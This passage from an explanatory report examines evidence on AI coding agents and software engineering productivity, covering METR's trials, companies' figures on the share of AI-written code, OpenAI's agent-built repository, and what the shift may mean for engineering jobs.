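The slowdown is now a historical result about early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code unusually well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying it to other settings or future models. The study also tested AI as an assistant, with the developer in charge throughout, so it could not show how an autonomous agent would perform alone. The more lasting finding is that the developers badly misjudged the effect, which is a reason to be wary of engineers' own reports that AI has made them faster.

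METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 but called them unreliable.

| Developers | Number | Change in time per task with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
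| Second trial, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect. The larger problem was that the experiment missed some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured, because the missing developers and tasks were mostly those for which AI seemed most useful.

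Agents also made it harder to measure the time spent on a task. A developer who hands a task to Codex or Claude Code may work on something else while it runs, and some participants could not say how much time the first task had taken them. An experiment that counts hours per task works much less well for agents than for tools that help a person type, because one engineer may have several agents running at once.

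METR has since tried other methods. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven technical staff who used Claude Code in January 2026 completed the tasks they gave it between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The paper treats this as a soft upper limit and suggests that the overall productivity gain was much lower, since people choose tasks that suit the agent. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

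Other research has not settled the size of the effect. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature on AI coding assistants, although a typical study used only five. They concluded that the tools can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. If that holds in ordinary work, it is a problem for Altman's picture of an agent under close human direction, because engineers who understand less of the code are less able to notice the agent's mistakes.

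## Use at work: who writes the code and whether engineers are still needed

In a March 2025 Stratechery interview, Ben Thompson asked Altman when AI would write half of all code. Altman answered that "in many companies, it's probably past 50% now". Thompson also asked whether OpenAI should still be hiring software engineers. Altman said each of them would "just do much, much more for a while", and after that "maybe we do need less software engineers".

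Altman gave no figures to support the 50%, which was probably too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's code in the low single digits before the company released Claude Code in February 2025. If one of the heaviest users of AI was at that level a month before Altman spoke, few ordinary companies can have been above 50%. He may have been using a broader measure, such as counting every line that a code editor completed for a programmer.

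### What a share of code measures

The share of code credited to AI depends on what a company counts. It can count the code that AI suggests, the code that programmers accept or the code that ends up in the product, and it can credit AI with all of a change that a person partly wrote. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's Greg Brockman put the share of code that models were "authoring or co-authoring" at about Anthropic's level, but "co-authoring" could cover widely varying amounts of AI involvement.

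Even a careful count of AI-written code leaves out most of the thinking. Suppose an engineer spends a morning finding out that payments fail because two systems round prices differently, then asks an agent for a three-line fix. The fix counts as 100% AI-written, although the engineer did most of the work. The count also leaves out deciding what to build, reviewing the code and repairing it later.

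The published figures use different definitions. The first two rows of the table come from Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026). The last comes from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale, which Montoro summarised in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026).

| Who gave the figure | Period | AI's share | What it covers |
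|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, OpenAI | December 2025 | 20%, rising to 80% | code written by agentic tools |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | spring 2026 | 75% | new code at Google |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | code merged into its codebase |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | over 90% | "contributions" to its code |

Montoro points out that the prospectus does not define "contribution", which could mean a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also does not specify how much of Claude's code goes into use without a person revising it.

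Anthropic's numbers are hard to reconcile if they all refer to lines of code. According to the prospectus, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. If Claude wrote 90% of those, the engineer would still be writing 450 by hand, over four times as many as before. That does not fit the prospectus's description of engineers who increasingly "direct and review". Either Claude's share of the lines is well above 90%, or the company measures contributions in a unit other than lines.

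More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful work. Anthropic had earlier reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The jump from 8 to 45 within one quarter may partly reflect a change of measure, since a few engineers running many agents can raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output.

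### A product with no hand-written code

OpenAI's most detailed evidence comes from a team that banned writing code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and had Codex write everything, including the tests and documentation. A harness is the set of tools, instructions and automatic checks around an agent. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product.

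Lopopolo gives the rate as 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, which is plausible. Three engineers would each have averaged 3.3 per day over 150 calendar days, or 4.6 over the roughly 108 working days in that period. But the team grew to seven, and an average of about four engineers gives 3.5 per working day.

A million lines in 108 working days is more than 9,000 a day, or about 2,300 for each of four engineers. Nobody can review that much code carefully and also do other work, so the team made human review optional and had agents check one another's changes. Brockman has said that OpenAI makes a human responsible for all the code it merges, but on this team a person could be responsible for code that no human had read.

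The engineers still chose priorities, turned users' complaints into precise requirements and checked whether the product worked. Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked tools and rules it needed. When it failed, the engineers looked for what was missing and had Codex add it. Later, the limit was how much testing people could do, so the engineers made it possible for Codex to run the application, click through it and read its logs.

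Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the repository, including bad ones, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The engineers then wrote their standards down as rules and scheduled Codex to look for violations and propose repairs. A person could review most of these repairs in under a minute.

By February 2026 Codex could take a single prompt in this repository, reproduce a bug, record a video of it, fix it, test the fix and merge the change, asking a person only when the task needed judgement. This is very close to the agent Friar had described to investors eleven months earlier. But the engineers had built the whole codebase to suit Codex, and Lopopolo warns against assuming the same results elsewhere "without similar investment". A bank with 20-year-old software and half its rules unwritten would be a much harder test. The team also does not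 know whether the design of an entirely agent-written system will stay coherent over years.

Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built the same product by hand to check the estimate. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The reported gain across the company was far smaller. At an event in December 2025, Romain Huet of OpenAI said that over 92% of technical staff used Codex and that engineers who used it merged about 70% more pull requests. If he was comparing them with colleagues who did not use it, those colleagues were under 8% of technical staff and probably unusual in other ways.

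*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website about the OpenAI project, concludes that a good harness "should not necessarily aim to fully eliminate human input", but should direct it to where it is most important.

### The change in late 2025

In a February 2026 post, summarised in gu-log's *Inside OpenAI* (2026), Brockman wrote that several of OpenAI's best engineers had told him their job had changed fundamentally since December. Before then, they had used Codex to write small tests. Now it wrote essentially all their code and handled much of their debugging and operations (keeping systems running). Brockman also acknowledged that managing poor AI-generated code was a problem.

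OpenAI's usage records broadly support his date. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by December 2025 the average engineer at the company used Codex for most of the work they did with OpenAI products. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which requires several agents working at once.

Programmers outside the company noticed the change at about the same time. *November Inflection* quotes Adam Tornhill, who had programmed for almost four decades: "Sometime in late 2025, I wrote my final lines of code." He has since released plenty of software, all written by agents under his direction. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reported in February that engineers at major technology companies had stopped writing code.

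In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Simon Willison explains that he had held back from relying on coding agents because he had to correct Claude Code so often that it was not clearly faster than working alone. With Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the first result was generally right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models made Codex reliable for many of his tasks too. Many programmers, he writes, experimented with the agents over the December holidays and were ready to use them for real work by January.

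Willison dates a second change to the summer of 2026, when models such as Claude Fable 5, given a goal and suitable tools, could keep trying until they solved the problem. By November he was writing that Fable 5.2 could build any software he could imagine and describe clearly. He doubts he will ever "go back to typing most of my code by hand".

Willison and Tornhill are experts directing agents on work they understand, so their experience may not apply to novices or large teams. They are also reporting impressions, but the change they describe, from writing code to directing agents that write it, is much harder to misjudge than a 20% difference in speed.

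### Whether typing was ever the job

The AI educator Jeremy Howard objects, as Willison did to NPR, that typing code was never most of an engineer's work. Embiricos roughly puts coding at 35% of engineers' time. If AI eliminated that time and changed nothing else, each engineer could produce 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.5, times as much. That gain would be useful, but far less than ten times, or even the four times that Anthropic's researchers estimated.

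Those larger gains are therefore possible only if agents also do much of the remaining 65%, and there is now considerable evidence that they do. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little background text, and Claude did the difficult part, the diagnosis, itself. It tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

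Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code succeeded at problems with no clear specification. In May 2026 the rate was 76%, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged a session successful only if the user had not needed to correct the agent. Users can miss mistakes, so the true rate is probably somewhat lower, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

In later examples, AI does more of the work. In a video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said that moving Claude to chips from a new manufacturer used to take dozens of engineers months, but that in 2026 a Claude model did it for AMD's chips in three days "with basically no human intervention". In September, Willison was telling audiences that only people could design a fun game. He later told Opus 5.5 that a strategy game it was building was not fun enough. The agent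 spent 12 hours playing the game, adding features and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

Howard's objection was a good answer to the claims of early 2025, when AI mostly wrote the code it was asked for. By late 2026 it is no longer a reason to think that agents can contribute only a little. It still applies to choosing goals, where Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement and where Willison still had to notice that the game was dull.

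Review is the other remaining constraint. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's is as good as theirs, and human review to become the bottleneck if it cannot keep up. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and became as good in 2026. Automated review helps only partly. When Anthropic tested its Claude reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai failures. An engineer can also lose track of the work too much to supervise it properly. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

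### Who profits from the forecasts

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell coding agents, and critics argue that the forecasts serve fundraising and sales. Some of the claims were made to investors, which supports that argument. Friar told an investors' conference that an OpenAI model was the best coder in the world, and Anthropic published its 90% figure in its S-1, a document written to sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes much of the filing as "playing the hits" for a new audience of investors. He says Anthropic's core business plan is to use each Claude model to help build the next, so a high share of AI-written code is also evidence for the plan.

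In a Hacker News thread about *Harness engineering*, a user called yurimo also questioned the choice of measure, asking why anyone would boast about a massive amount of code. Yurimo argued that good engineers try to write less code, while AI providers charge more when their models produce more.

The companies' conflict of interest is a good reason to doubt the multiples of 10 and 45, but a poor reason to doubt that their engineers now write little code by hand. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus, so an invented figure is unlikely, though a flattering definition is still possible. Anthropic also weakened its own sales pitch by calling its eightfold increase an overstatement. Programmers who do not sell models describe the same change in their work, although Willison's blog carries advertising from companies that make tools for coding agents.

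### Fewer engineers, or more software

Altman's public statements in 2026 were mixed. At an OpenAI town hall in January, he said he expected there to be more engineers. In February he said that Codex had left him feeling "a little useless", and in March he thanked programmers for their work and received angry replies. The town hall forecast is consistent with what he told Thompson, which was that demand for engineers might fall after a period in which each engineer did more. But he gave no date for the end of that period, so almost any employment figure would fit his view.

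If AI doubles what each engineer can produce, a company needs half as many engineers to produce the same amount of software, the same number to produce twice as much, and more if demand more than doubles. AI companies have seen some of this extra demand themselves. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic counts this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so it did not take work away from engineers. Lopopolo's team more than doubled in size while its agents wrote all the code, and its throughput rose as it grew, which is a reason to hire more engineers.

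But these companies are unusually rich and fast-growing, and they have long lists of software they want. A firm that needs only a payroll system and a website may spend less on engineers instead. Anthropic thinks a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. If that is right, demand for engineers will depend largely on whether there is ten times as much work worth doing.

National job figures reflect interest rates and earlier over-hiring as well as any effect of AI, but the timing helps to separate them. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, while technology companies were cutting staff they had over-hired during the pandemic. Coding agents were not yet reliable enough for everyday work then, so their effect should appear mainly from 2026 onwards. The clearest sign of it would be a steeper fall in jobs for programmers than for other office workers at the same companies,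 who face the same pressures.
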